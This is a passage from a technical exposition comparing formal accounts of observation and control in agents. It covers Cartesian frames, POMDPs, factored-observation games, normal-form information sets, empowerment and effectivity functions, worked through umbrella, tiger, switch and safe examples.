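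Kovařík and colleagues proved that discarding the public sets and the information sets of waiting players turns these games into classical trees with perfect recall and consistent timing, and that every such tree can be obtained this way. Different factored-observation games can produce the same tree, so the original game cannot be recovered from the tree alone. The discarded information does not affect which strategies are available, but it helps in solving large games because players can restrict their reasoning to histories in the current public set, since they know everyone else can rule out the rest too. *Student of Games*, which presents a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, uses this formalism.

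### From an information set to a belief

An information set does not specify how likely each of its positions is. In the tiger problem, the agent can calculate these probabilities from the starting probabilities and the accuracy of its hearing. When there are other players, these probabilities also depend on their strategies.

Suppose the second player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and the first player bets. The second player's information set contains two positions, one where the first player has the jack and one where the first player has the king. These are equally likely after the deal, but they may not be after the bet, because the first player may bet more often with one card than with the other.

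| How often the first player bets with a jack | How often with a king | Second player's belief in the king |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 0.50 |
| One time in three | Always | 0.75 |
| Never | Always | 1.00 |

Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king, so it is better than folding only when the belief in the king is below 0.75. The second player should therefore call in the first case and fold in the last, although the information set is the same. If the first player's strategy is never to bet, Bayes' rule gives no belief after a bet, since it would require dividing by zero.

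A player with perfect recall can ignore their own strategy in this calculation. All positions in the set follow the same actions by that player, so the probabilities of those actions cancel out. They do not cancel for the absent-minded driver. If we count visits, the driver's belief in being at the first junction is 1/(1 + p), where p is the probability the driver is trying to choose.

Factored-observation games have a counterpart to the POMDP's belief state, called a public belief state. It combines the public observations so far with a probability distribution over each player's possible information states. In Kuhn poker after a bet, it would include, for each player, the probability that they hold each card. Calculating it requires knowing the strategies the players have used so far, which Kovařík and colleagues assume for this purpose to be public knowledge.

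## Observation as the ability to make a choice depend on a fact

A Cartesian frame contains no signals and no positions at which the agent moves, so any account of observation has to rely on the pattern of entries in the matrix. Garrabrant proposes that an agent observes a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. For example, only a traveller who sees the weather can choose to carry an umbrella when it rains and leave it at home otherwise.

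### The definition

A fact is a set S of possible worlds. "It is raining", for example, is the set {ur, nr}. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, S is observable if, for any two options a and b, the agent also has an option c that acts as a when S holds and as b when it does not. In symbols, for every column e:

- if c · e is in S, then c · e = a · e
- if c · e is not in S, then c · e = b · e

Whether S holds depends on the world that c produces, so some facts cannot be observed. Suppose the blind traveller tries to observe "I am carrying an umbrella", with n as option a and u as option b. The required option would leave the umbrella at home if the traveller carries it, and carry it if the traveller leaves it at home. No row can do this, so adding more rows would not help. For S to be observable, each column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone must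 determine whether S holds.

This makes the umbrella matrices quick to check. Four worlds allow 16 possible facts, but only four of these put each column wholly on one side: rain, sun, the fact that is always true (W) and the fact that is never true (the empty set). The last two are observable in every frame, because a itself meets the definition for W and b does for the empty set, so only rain and sun need checking. In the blind matrix, conditioning on rain with a = u and b = n would require a row containing both ur and ns, and no such row exists. The sighted matrix has a row for every combination of a rainy cell and a sunny cell, so for any a and b, some row contains a's rainy cell and b's sunny cell. Both travellers therefore observe W and the empty set, but only the sighted traveller also observes rain and sun.

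If two facts S and T are both observable, then so are "not S", "S or T" and "S and T".

- **Not S.** Acting as a when S is false and as b when S is true is the same as conditioning on S with a and b swapped.
- **S or T.** Since S is observable, some option c acts as a when S holds and as b otherwise. Since T is observable, some option d acts as a when T holds and as c otherwise. If T holds, d acts as a. If T fails, d acts as c, which means as a if S holds and as b if neither does. So d is the option we need.
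- **S and T.** This is the same fact as "not (not S or not T)", so it follows from the other two.

An agent that observes both rain and wind can act on any combination of them. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* contrasts this with models that separate an agent's immediate sensory data from what it can work out. But an agent does not observe every logical consequence of a fact it observes. "It is raining or I am carrying an umbrella" follows from "it is raining", but when it is not raining, its truth depends on whether the agent chooses to carry an umbrella, so even an agent that observes rain cannot observe it.

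The definition is strict because it applies to any two options. Suppose the sighted traveller gains a fifth option, staying in bed, but has to choose it before opening the curtains. Rain is no longer observable, because no option amounts to "stay in bed if it rains, otherwise carry an umbrella". Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, calls the criterion "very black-or-white", since one missing conditional policy is enough to fail it. Adding options can make an observable fact unobservable, but removing columns never does.

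### Splitting the agent by case

Garrabrant gives eight definitions of observability and proves them equivalent. They express four ideas, each in two ways. One is that moving the fact from the environment to the agent and back again leaves the frame unchanged. The other three are conditional policies, splitting the agent by case, and replacing the agent with a team.

The definition above, which uses conditional policies for a fact that is either true or false, extends to any finite list of cases of which exactly one holds, such as rain, sun and snow. The agent observes which case holds if, for every way of assigning an option to each case, it has a single option that carries out the whole assignment. The sighted traveller has four options and two cases, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 assignments. The four options are enough because each carries out four assignments. For example, assigning u to rain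 and n to sun has the same result as assigning "u if and only if r" to both.

We split the agent using an operation called assuming. Assuming S means deleting every column that does not guarantee S. If we assume rain in the sighted matrix, one column remains, with two distinct rows, ur and nr. If we assume sun, the rows are us and ns. To put the agent back together, we let the environment choose which of the two problems the agent will face and require the agent to choose an answer to each in advance.

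| Answer if rain, answer if sun | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u, u | ur | us |
| n, n | nr | ns |
| u, n | ur | ns |
| n, u | nr | us |

As Garrabrant's slides show, this is the sighted matrix again. A fact is observable exactly when splitting and recombining gives back the original frame, ignoring duplicates. The blind traveller fails this test because assuming rain and assuming sun gives the same two halves as before, and recombining them produces the sighted matrix, which has two extra rows. Recombining always supplies every conditional policy, so it leaves a frame unchanged only if the frame already had them all. The test also excludes facts that the agent influences. As Shah explains, a column with some outcomes in S and some outside it disappears from both halves, and recombining them cannot restore it.

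The third idea keeps all the columns and replaces the traveller with a team of two. One member decides about the umbrella if it rains, and the other decides if it is sunny. The member who decides in the rain faces this frame:

| | rain | sun, umbrella taken | sun, umbrella left |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | ns |
| n | nr | us | ns |

On a sunny day, the umbrella is part of this member's environment, because the other member decides about it. Garrabrant calls such an agent powerless outside S, where S is the fact that it is raining. Formally, if any option leads to a world outside S in some column, every option leads to that same world in that column.

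The other member's frame is the mirror image. To combine the two, we let each member choose freely and keep only the environments in which both frames give the same world. The two that remain are rain and sun. In each, one member's choice takes effect and the other member treats that choice as given. Each member has two choices, so the team has four options and two columns, which is the sighted matrix again. The cases are observable exactly when the agent is equivalent to such a team, with each member powerless outside its own case.

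### Updateful and updateless observation

Garrabrant describes the splitting definition as updateful and the team definition as updateless. In the splitting definition, each part of the agent is promised that its own case will hold, while in the team definition, each member is promised that its choices make no difference in the other cases. So when an updateful agent sees rain, it acts as if the sunny worlds did not exist. When an updateless agent sees rain, it becomes the version of itself whose choices affect only the rainy worlds, but the sunny worlds stay in the model.

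Because the definitions are equivalent, this difference matters only when the agent's observation of the fact is approximate. Garrabrant prefers the updateless definition for this reason, even though it is more complicated. Under that definition, part of an agent can have a very small effect on worlds outside its own case. Assuming has no similar middle ground, since it either keeps a column or deletes it.

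The fallible forecast shows the difference between the updateful and updateless approaches. Rain has probability 0.3 and the forecast is right four times out of five, so rain with a forecast of rain has probability 0.24, and sun with a forecast of rain has probability 0.14. To treat the forecast as an observation of rain in the updateful way, we would delete the sunny worlds, which make up more than a third of the occasions on which the traveller hears that forecast. In the updateless way, the part of the traveller that responds to a forecast of rain has no power over four-fifths of the sunny worlds and some power over the rest. But "four-fifths" comes from the probabilities, which a frame leaves out, so the modeller would have to put them back to make "a very small effect" precise.

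### Observability depends on the level of detail

Whether a fact is observable also depends on how much detail the worlds include. In Garrabrant's *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI receives a number and has to answer whether it is prime. It can compute the answer and then report it correctly or incorrectly, but computing makes it hot. It can also say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, either staying cool or becoming hot by wasting energy. Each world specifies whether the number is prime (P) or not (N), whether the answer is accurate (A) or inaccurate (I), and whether the AI is hot (H) or cool (C).

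| | Prime | Not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| Compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| Say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

The AI cannot observe whether the number is prime. Let a and b be the two cool options. An option that acts as a for primes and as b for other numbers would be accurate and cool in both columns (PAC and NAC), but no row has those entries.

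Suppose we coarsen the worlds by deleting the third letter, so that they no longer record temperature. The last two rows become duplicates of the two above them. The four distinct rows contain every combination of accurate and inaccurate answers, just as the sighted umbrella matrix contains every combination of cells. The AI can now observe whether the number is prime, although its options have not changed.

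Coarsening can create observables in this way but cannot destroy them, as long as the coarser worlds can still express the fact. Two options that match in every detail still match when some details are removed. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* explains the example by noting that, for a fact to be observable, an agent following a conditional policy must be indistinguishable, in each case, from an agent following the corresponding fixed policy. An AI that computes differs internally from one that does not, so the fact is observable only at a level of description that omits this difference.

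Most real observations leave some trace of this kind, such as the time they take. A traveller who is free not to look out of the window cannot observe the weather if the worlds record whether the traveller looked. The option of not looking causes the problem. If we delete the two cool rows from the prime example, the remaining rows again contain every combination, so the AI can observe whether the number is prime even though the worlds record temperature. The AI has fewer options but can observe more, because every remaining option makes it hot.

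Garrabrant and colleagues relate levels of description to a problem from Leonard Savage's decision theory. People make decisions in a "small world", a description coarse enough for them to manage, and the best choice there may not be the best in a more detailed description. The prime-number example without temperature is such a small world, in which a correct answer appears to have no downside for the AI.

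### The bystander

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* also considers a bystander with no choices. The environment determines both the weather and the umbrella, so the frame has one row and four columns.

| | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only option | ur | us | nr | ns |

The bystander can observe all 16 facts. It has only one option, so a and b must both be that option, and taking it already amounts to doing a if S holds and b if S doesn't. The definition therefore counts an agent with no choices as able to observe facts it has no information about, such as the weather outside a prisoner's windowless cell.

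The same thing can happen in a single column. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the sighted umbrella matrix has a third column in which a meteor hits the earth before the traveller is born. Every option gives the same world in that column, so every plan that depends on the meteor is trivially available, and the traveller counts as observing the meteor even though it prevented their birth.

Garrabrant accepts that it seems bizarre to say that an agent we might think of as blind can observe everything. Garrabrant replies that the theory starts from the choices an agent can make, so its closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition those choices on. Observability is a property of the agent's whole set of options, rather than an action such as turning on the Weather Channel.

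This reply is consistent, and the POMDP partly supports it. Information can't raise the expected reward of an agent with only one policy, so a bystander's expected reward is the same with or without a window. But the two bystanders would have different belief states in a POMDP, whereas they have the same frame because neither can act on what the window shows. The definition can also count an agent as observing something it never sees, because it only requires that the agent can make its choice depend on the fact. The traveller who leaves instructions with a butler sees nothing before choosing, but has the same matrix as the sighted traveller and therefore observes the rain.

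### Reliability

We can write one round of the tiger problem as a frame to see what happens to unreliable observations. The agent hears one sound and then has to open a door. Each column specifies where the tiger is and which side the sound comes from. The cells below show only the result, but the full worlds also include the tiger's location and the sound.

| | Tiger left, sound left | Tiger left, sound right | Tiger right, sound left | Tiger right, sound right |
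|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | tiger | tiger | reward | reward |
| Open right | reward | reward | tiger | tiger |
| Open the door away from the sound | reward | tiger | tiger | reward |
| Open the door the sound came from | tiger | reward | reward | tiger |

The agent can observe the sound, because it can choose a door separately for each possible sound. It can't observe the tiger's location. If it could choose a door based on the location, some row would have the reward in all four columns, but none does.

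The matrix does not depend on how reliable the agent's hearing is, as long as it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time, opening the door away from the sound has an expected reward of −6.5. At 51 per cent this falls to −43.9, hardly better than the −45 for picking a door without listening. At 50 per cent the sound carries no information about the tiger, yet the matrix is still the same. It changes only when the hearing is perfect, because the two middle columns then have probability zero. If we leave them out, the remaining cells follow the pattern of the sighted umbrella matrix, so the tiger's location is observable.

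Coarsening the worlds makes the difficulty worse. If the worlds record the tiger's location and the result but not the sound, the agent observes only the two trivial facts, even if its hearing is right 99 per cent of the time. The sound is no longer a fact about these worlds, and the location still isn't observable.

Adding probabilities to the columns would distinguish the cases, but the definition of observability would still not use them. One could relax the definition so that a conditional policy could fail with some probability. Opening the door away from the sound would then count as conditioning on the tiger's location with a failure rate of 15 or 49 per cent. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* expresses the hope that the approach will lead to partial and approximate versions of such concepts, but its definition is exact.

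### Information sets without a tree

Game theorists had already defined a similar notion for games in normal form. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, started from the fact that game trees with different information sets can have the same reduced normal form, which is the table left after merging strategies that always give the same payoffs. This makes it hard to believe both that information sets matter to how people should play and that the reduced table contains everything that matters. Mailath and colleagues resolved this conflict by identifying a property of information sets that the table captures, which they called strategic independence, and using it to define normal-form information sets.

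*Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994) describes normal-form information sets as situations in which players can make certain decisions as if they knew that their opponents had chosen from a particular subset of strategies. A normal-form information set consists of a set X of the player's own strategies and a set Y of combinations of the opponents' strategies. For any two strategies a and b in X, X must contain a strategy that gives the same payoffs as a against everything in Y and the same payoffs as b against everything else.

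This is almost the definition of an observable. Suppose the environment is the opponent, X is the set of all the agent's options, Y is the set of columns in which S holds, and the cells contain payoffs. If every column determines whether S holds, then S is observable exactly when X and Y form a normal-form information set.

One difference is that X can leave out some of the player's strategies. The traveller who may stay in bed cannot observe rain in Garrabrant's sense. But if X contains only the four strategies that involve getting up, X and the rainy column form a normal-form information set. Such a set represents information that arrives only after the player makes a certain move. Garrabrant treats such cases separately by defining what an agent can observe after a given time.

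The two definitions also describe the fact differently. In a normal-form information set, Y is a set of the opponents' strategies, so the player cannot influence it. Garrabrant starts from a set of worlds, S, and the agent may be able to influence whether the world is in S. If S is observable, it follows from the definition of observability that the environment determines this.

Finally, the game theorists compare payoffs where Garrabrant compares worlds, so the payoffs set the level of detail. If the AI in the prime example is rewarded only for accuracy, its six strategies and the "prime" column form a normal-form information set. If getting hot also lowers its payoff, the six strategies no longer form one with that column, but the four that make it hot still do.

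These results also limit what can be inferred from a matrix about the order of events. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes much of the theory as an attempt to infer extensive-form games from normal-form ones. According to *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023), a normal-form information set is one for which some game tree with the same table has a corresponding information set. The actual game may have a different tree.

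A single tree cannot always include all the normal-form information sets. In Swinkels and colleagues' terminology, a tree represents a table if, in every situation these sets describe, the player knows that the opponents have chosen from the relevant subset. Their algorithm produces a representation whenever one exists, but the discussion-paper version shows that some tables have none. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger add in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that a game's reduced normal form may not be enough to reconstruct its tree.

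## Control as raising a probability and control as guaranteeing an outcome

In a POMDP, an agent controls an outcome to the extent that its choice of policy changes the outcome's probability. In game theory and in Cartesian frames, an agent controls an outcome if it can guarantee that outcome whatever the other players or the environment do. An agent that can make an outcome very likely but can't guarantee it may have nearly complete control by the first standard and none by the second.

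### Control as a probability

The traveller who cannot see the weather stays dry with probability 1 if they carry the umbrella and 0.7 if they leave it at home, so the choice of policy can change this probability by up to 0.3. The probability of rain is 0.3 under every policy, so the traveller has no control over it. Expected reward allows the same comparison between policies, but weights each outcome by how good it is.

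Suppose an agent operates a lamp with a switch that, 1 per cent of the time, does the opposite of what the agent chooses. The agent can give the lamp a 0.99 chance of being on or a 0.99 chance of being off. If the agent can see the lamp and try again, and failures are independent, the chance of success rises to 0.9999 with two attempts and 0.999999 with three, but no number of attempts brings it to 1.

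If the number of steps is fixed, an algorithm can determine whether any policy raises the probability of success above a given threshold, because there are finitely many policies to check. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can do this for every POMDP when the number of steps is unlimited. A program that checks longer and longer plans will eventually find one that passes the threshold if one exists, but it may search forever if none does. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* explains that a finite set of states still allows infinitely many belief states.

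The proof covers even agents that observe nothing, whose policies are just sequences of actions. It relies on an older result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that move at random between a few states as they read a string of symbols. Rote, in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, derives that result from the Post correspondence problem, a puzzle that gives a list of pairs of strings, such as (a, ab) and (bb, b), and asks for a sequence of pairs whose first strings and second strings join up to the same text. Taking these two pairs in order gives "abb" both times. No algorithm can decide, for every such puzzle, whether it has a solution. Rote converts the pairs into actions on a machine with seven states, so that a sequence of actions reaches the goal state with probability above 1/7 exactly when the corresponding pairs solve the puzzle.

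In Rote's construction, the margin above 1/7 shrinks at least a hundredfold with each extra action, but the difficulty also arises when the probabilities are far apart. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) describes a further result of Madani and colleagues. Suppose we know that either some sequence of actions succeeds with probability at least 0.99, or every sequence succeeds with probability at most 0.01. No algorithm can always tell which is true, so no algorithm can even roughly estimate the best achievable probability in every case.

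Discounting makes rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing, so, as *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) notes, one can approximate the best discounted reward to any precision. The exact threshold question remains undecidable, because no approximation can settle it if the best reward equals the threshold.

Checking for a guarantee is easier. Whether a single agent has a policy that is certain to reach the goal depends only on which states are possible after each action and observation, not on how probable they are. With n states, there are only 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of possible states, so an algorithm can search them all.

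### Empowerment

The probabilities above concern one chosen outcome, whereas empowerment measures the agent's overall influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, and Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, define it as the channel capacity between the agent's actions and the state that follows them. This capacity is the most information the resulting state could give about the agent's actions, across all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose them.

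For the unreliable switch, let A be the agent's choice and L the state of the lamp. The information that L carries about A is

I(A; L) = H(L) − H(L | A)

where H(L) is the uncertainty about the lamp, in bits, and H(L | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the choice. The second term comes only from the switch's errors:

H(L | A) = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.066 + 0.014 ≈ 0.08

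The first term is at most 1 bit, when the lamp is equally likely to be on or off. The agent can make this happen by choosing "on" half the time. The agent's empowerment is therefore about 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits.

| How often the switch does the opposite | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| 1% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

A switch that is wrong 99 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, because the agent can choose the opposite of what it wants. If the switch is wrong 50 per cent of the time, the agent's choice does not change the probability that the lamp is on.

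An agent's empowerment can depend on whether the result is defined as a state or an observation. Lucas and Precup's formula uses the next state, while *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version in terms of the agent's next observation. If the lamp is in another room and the agent never learns whether it is on, its empowerment is 0.92 bits by the first definition and zero by the second.

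Abel and colleagues also adopt a version, due to Capdepuy, for agents that respond to what they observe. Suppose an agent watches ten coin tosses and makes each action a copy of the previous toss. Its actions and observations share nine bits of information, although the actions affect nothing. Capdepuy's version avoids this mistake by using directed information:

I(A → O) = Σᵢ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

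Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations provide. Every term is zero for the copying agent. The nine bits flow from observations to actions, so they count toward its plasticity.

### The power to force an outcome

Game theorists use effectivity functions to describe control without probabilities. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, studied committees in which members can vote together. An effectivity function specifies, for each group of members and each set of possible outcomes, whether the group can force the final outcome into that set. The relevant case here is a group with only one member.

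"Can force" has two possible meanings, which Aumann (1961) distinguished for payoffs in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. A player is α-effective for a set of outcomes if a single strategy leads to an outcome in the set whatever the others do. A player is β-effective for the set if, for each thing the others might do, the player has some strategy that leads to an outcome in it, though not necessarily the same strategy each time.

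Consider a safe with three possible codes and a robber who can enter one number.

| | Code is 1 | Code is 2 | Code is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 1 | open | shut | shut |
| Enter 2 | shut | open | shut |
| Enter 3 | shut | shut | open |

Every column contains "open", so for each code some number opens the safe, and the robber is β-effective for opening it. The robber is not α-effective, because no row consists entirely of "open" and so no single number works for every code. If the robber can first read the code on a slip of paper, "enter the number on the paper" is a single strategy that always works, and the robber becomes α-effective.

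The same problem arises in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language for stating what agents can bring about over time whatever other agents do. In basic ATL, a strategy may depend on the complete state of the world, including facts the agent does not know. The robber then counts as able to open the safe, because "enter whatever the code is" is a permitted strategy. Versions of ATL for agents with incomplete information require uniform strategies, in which the agent takes the same action in any two situations it cannot tell apart. Information sets impose the same rule in a game tree.

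*Constructive Knowledge* (Jamroga and Ågotnes, 2007) shows that an agent can have a successful uniform strategy without knowing which one it is. Suppose another agent has set the safe's code to 23087 and left. "Enter 23087 regardless of anything" is a uniform strategy, since it never varies, and it opens the safe. The robber knows that some such strategy works, but not which one. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) therefore uses strongly uniform strategies, which must also succeed from every starting state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. "Enter 23087" fails this test because the code might be 23088. Strong uniformity has the same structure as α-effectiveness, with the states the agent considers possible in place of the other players' strategies.

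### What randomising adds

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins if the coins match.

| | Second shows heads | Second shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| First shows heads | match | mismatch |
| First shows tails | mismatch | match |

Neither player can guarantee a match or a mismatch, since the other's choice can always change the result. *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026) uses this example to show that one player's lack of control does not give the other control. However, if one player could force a match, the other could not force a mismatch.

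Suppose the first player shows heads with probability q. The chance of a match is q if the second player shows heads and 1 − q if the second player shows tails, so the first player can guarantee only the smaller probability. This is greatest at q = 1/2, where a match has probability 1/2 against any opponent. Randomising therefore raises the guaranteed probability of a match from 0 to 1/2, but it does not guarantee a match.

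Randomising also weakens the player who replies. If the first player knew which side the second would show, they could guarantee a match. But if the second player tosses a fair coin, every reply has a 1/2 chance of a match, even if the first player knows this strategy. The two limits are then equal. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, they are equal in every finite two-player game when we measure success by expected payoff, so α- and β-effectiveness coincide. Aumann gives a three-player example in which they still differ, because two players need at least zero each and the third can push one of them below zero whatever fixed joint strategy the two use.

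The robber can guarantee a 1/100,000 probability of success, whatever the code is, by choosing at random among the 100,000 five-digit codes. This guarantee, unlike the probabilities in an ordinary POMDP, requires no assumption about how the code was chosen.

Latha and colleagues study models that combine probabilities with guarantees. In a robust POMDP, an adversarial environment picks the transition probabilities at every step from within a known range. The value of the problem is the highest expected reward the agent can guarantee, whatever the environment picks. For example, if the switch's error rate may be anything from 0 to 5 per cent, the agent can guarantee a probability of at least 0.95 that the lamp is on. Latha and colleagues prove that a broad class of these models is equivalent to games with partial observation.

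### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

Garrabrant's definitions of control start from guarantees. A fact S is ensurable if some row of the frame lies entirely inside S, and preventable if some row lies entirely outside it. It is controllable if it is both. In symbols, with a ranging over the agent's options and e over the environment's:

- S is ensurable if there is an a such that, for every e, a · e is in S.
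- S is preventable if there is an a such that, for every e, a · e is not in S.

If we treat the environment as the other player, "ensurable" means the same as "α-effective". Both require a single option that gives a world in S in every column. β-effectiveness requires only that every column contain some world in S.

The umbrella problem shows how these definitions compare with probabilities. The table lists the lowest and highest probability that the traveller can give each fact when the chance of rain is 0.3, as in the original problem.

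| Fact | Without seeing the weather | After seeing the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying an umbrella | 0 to 1, controllable | 0 to 1, controllable |
| Staying dry | 0.7 to 1, ensurable only | 0.7 to 1, ensurable only |
| Carrying an umbrella exactly when it rains | 0.3 to 0.7, neither | 0 to 1, controllable |
| Rain | 0.3, neither | 0.3, neither |

When there are finitely many columns and each has a positive probability, a fact is ensurable if its highest probability is 1 and preventable if its lowest is 0. The definitions do not distinguish among intermediate probabilities. Staying dry is not controllable because the day may be sunny, so the traveller cannot guarantee getting wet. Wang's classification includes such one-sided powers. A board member with a veto can stop a motion but cannot pass it alone, while someone with access to an emergency button can cause a shutdown but cannot stop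 others from causing one.

Seeing the weather gives the traveller two conditional policies, which make carrying the umbrella depend on the weather. The blind traveller has a suitable choice for rain and another for sun, but no single option that suits both. Garrabrant's slides list seven ensurable facts for the blind traveller, of which two are controllable: carrying the umbrella and not carrying it. They list nine for the sighted traveller, of which four are controllable. The two new ones are carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains and carrying it exactly when it is sunny.

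An agent that can ensure a fact can also ensure any weaker fact. A traveller who can guarantee carrying an umbrella can also guarantee staying dry. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats this as an advantage over models with a fixed output channel, because the modeller need not decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. The speaker can ensure both. A controllable fact, however, may not remain controllable when weakened, because a weaker fact is harder to prevent.

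An agent controls something exactly when two of its rows have no world in common, because it can then ensure the set of worlds in one row by choosing that row and prevent it by choosing the other. This makes it easy to see how the unreliable switch fares. If we treat its error as a single event, the frame is:

| | Switch works | Switch does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on | lamp on | lamp off |
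| Choose off | lamp off | lamp on |

This is the same pattern as matching pennies. Both rows contain both worlds, so the agent controls nothing, despite its 0.92 bits of empowerment. The frame would be the same if the switch failed half the time and the agent had no influence. Further attempts would not help either, because the frame would still have a column in which every attempt fails.

Lucas and Precup's road environment gives a case between full control and none. A car on a five-lane road can steer one lane left, go straight or steer one lane right, and then the wind moves it one lane left, leaves it alone or moves it one lane right, with equal probability. From the middle lane, the frame is:

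| | Wind to the left | No wind | Wind to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | lane 1 | lane 2 | lane 3 |
| Go straight | lane 2 | lane 3 | lane 4 |
| Steer right | lane 3 | lane 4 | lane 5 |

The driver can steer left to ensure that the car ends up in one of the first three lanes. But every row contains lane 3, so the driver controls nothing. The driver's empowerment is 0.67 bits, reached by steering left and right equally often. The lane then has 2.25 bits of uncertainty, of which the wind accounts for 1.58.

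These results depend on how much detail the worlds include. If the worlds also specify whether the switch worked, the two rows of the switch frame no longer overlap. The agent then controls whether "the lamp is on and the switch worked, or the lamp is off and it didn't", which amounts to controlling its own choice, but it still doesn't control the lamp. Leaving out details can therefore remove control, whereas it can create observables.

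### The meteor

Garrabrant's meteor example shows how hard it can be to guarantee an outcome. The sighted traveller's frame has a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the traveller is born.

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | m |
| n | nr | ns | m |
| u if and only if r | ur | ns | m |
| u if and only if s | nr | us | m |

The traveller had four controllable facts without the meteor but has none with it, because every row now contains the world m. The traveller can ensure only facts that include m and prevent only facts that exclude it, so there is no fact the traveller can both ensure and prevent. The same happens in any frame with a column that the agent cannot affect, however many other columns it can affect completely.

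The probabilistic measures hardly change if the meteor is unlikely. If the chance of a strike is one in a million, the traveller can still carry an umbrella with probability 0.999999. Even a 1 per cent chance leaves the traveller with 0.99 bits of influence over whether the result is "umbrella", "no umbrella" or "meteor". A switch that fails equally often gives only 0.92 bits, because an unlit lamp could mean either that the agent chose "off" or that the switch failed, whereas a meteor strike is recognisable as a failure.

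The traveller can still ensure nine facts in the frame, each an old one with m added, such as "if there is no meteor, I carry an umbrella". *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests that ensurable facts could be treated as the agent's outputs, which would avoid the odd conclusion that an agent has no outputs if it might never have existed. But the traveller can ensure the umbrella conditional without being able to prevent it, so ensurability alone leaves out the ability to choose either way, which "control" usually implies.

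Garrabrant's preferred repair is an operation called assuming, which deletes the columns that do not guarantee a given fact. If we assume there is no meteor, the third column disappears and the traveller can again control all four facts. The claim that the traveller controls whether they carry an umbrella is now conditional on no meteor striking.

The frame has no probabilities, so it can't be used to judge which assumptions are reasonable. Assuming that a one-in-a-million meteor won't strike and assuming that a coin lands heads both simply delete columns. If we assume that the switch works, the agent controls the lamp, even if the switch fails half the time. If we assume that the code is 23087, the robber can ensure that the safe opens. Deleting columns never removes a controllable fact as long as at least one column remains, so with enough assumptions a modeller can give an agent control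 over anything that its choice affects in some column.

Assuming also discards information about what happens when the assumption is false. Suppose the agent can choose between two switches, one of which starts a fire when it fails. If we assume that both work, their rows become identical, and the frame no longer contains a reason to prefer the safer one. Or suppose the traveller is alive when the meteor approaches and can deflect it. Assuming that no meteor strikes deletes the column in which the meteor approaches, because a strike is still possible there. That column is the only environment in which the ability to deflect a meteor matters.

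One could instead add probabilities to the columns and tolerate a small rate of failure. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the agent with the unreliable switch would control the lamp, and a sufficiently unlikely meteor would make no difference. This restores much of the POMDP's notion of control but loses a useful property of guarantees, which is that an option that ensures each of a hundred facts also ensures all of them together. If an agent operates a hundred switches that each work independently with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them work is only about 37 per cent.

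## Whether an agent can observe what it controls

In a Cartesian frame, an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact, as long as the environment has at least one option. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* derives this from the definitions of observation and control alone, without using time or causes. For example, the traveller who sees the weather can observe rain but not control it, and can control carrying the umbrella but not observe it.

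### The proof

As the umbrella matrices illustrated, an observable fact cannot vary within a column. To prove this, suppose S is observable, but some column e contains both a world in S and a world outside it. Let a be an option that gives a world in S in this column, and b one that gives a world outside S. Since S is observable, the agent must have an option c that acts as b when S holds and as a when it doesn't. Now combine c with e:

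- If c · e is in S, then c · e = b · e, which is outside S.
- If c · e is outside S, then c · e = a · e, which is in S.

Both cases are contradictory, so no such column exists. In words, c would have to make S false exactly when S is true.

A controllable fact S, by contrast, needs one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside it. Those two rows differ on S in every column, and a difference in one column is enough to make S unobservable. A controllable fact is therefore unobservable whenever there is at least one column.

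The contradiction cannot arise in a frame with no columns. A frame can lose all its columns when we assume something that no column guarantees. If we assume that the blind traveller carries the umbrella, we delete both columns, because neither guarantees it. Both rows are then empty, and an empty row lies both inside and outside every fact, so the traveller counts as observing and controlling everything.

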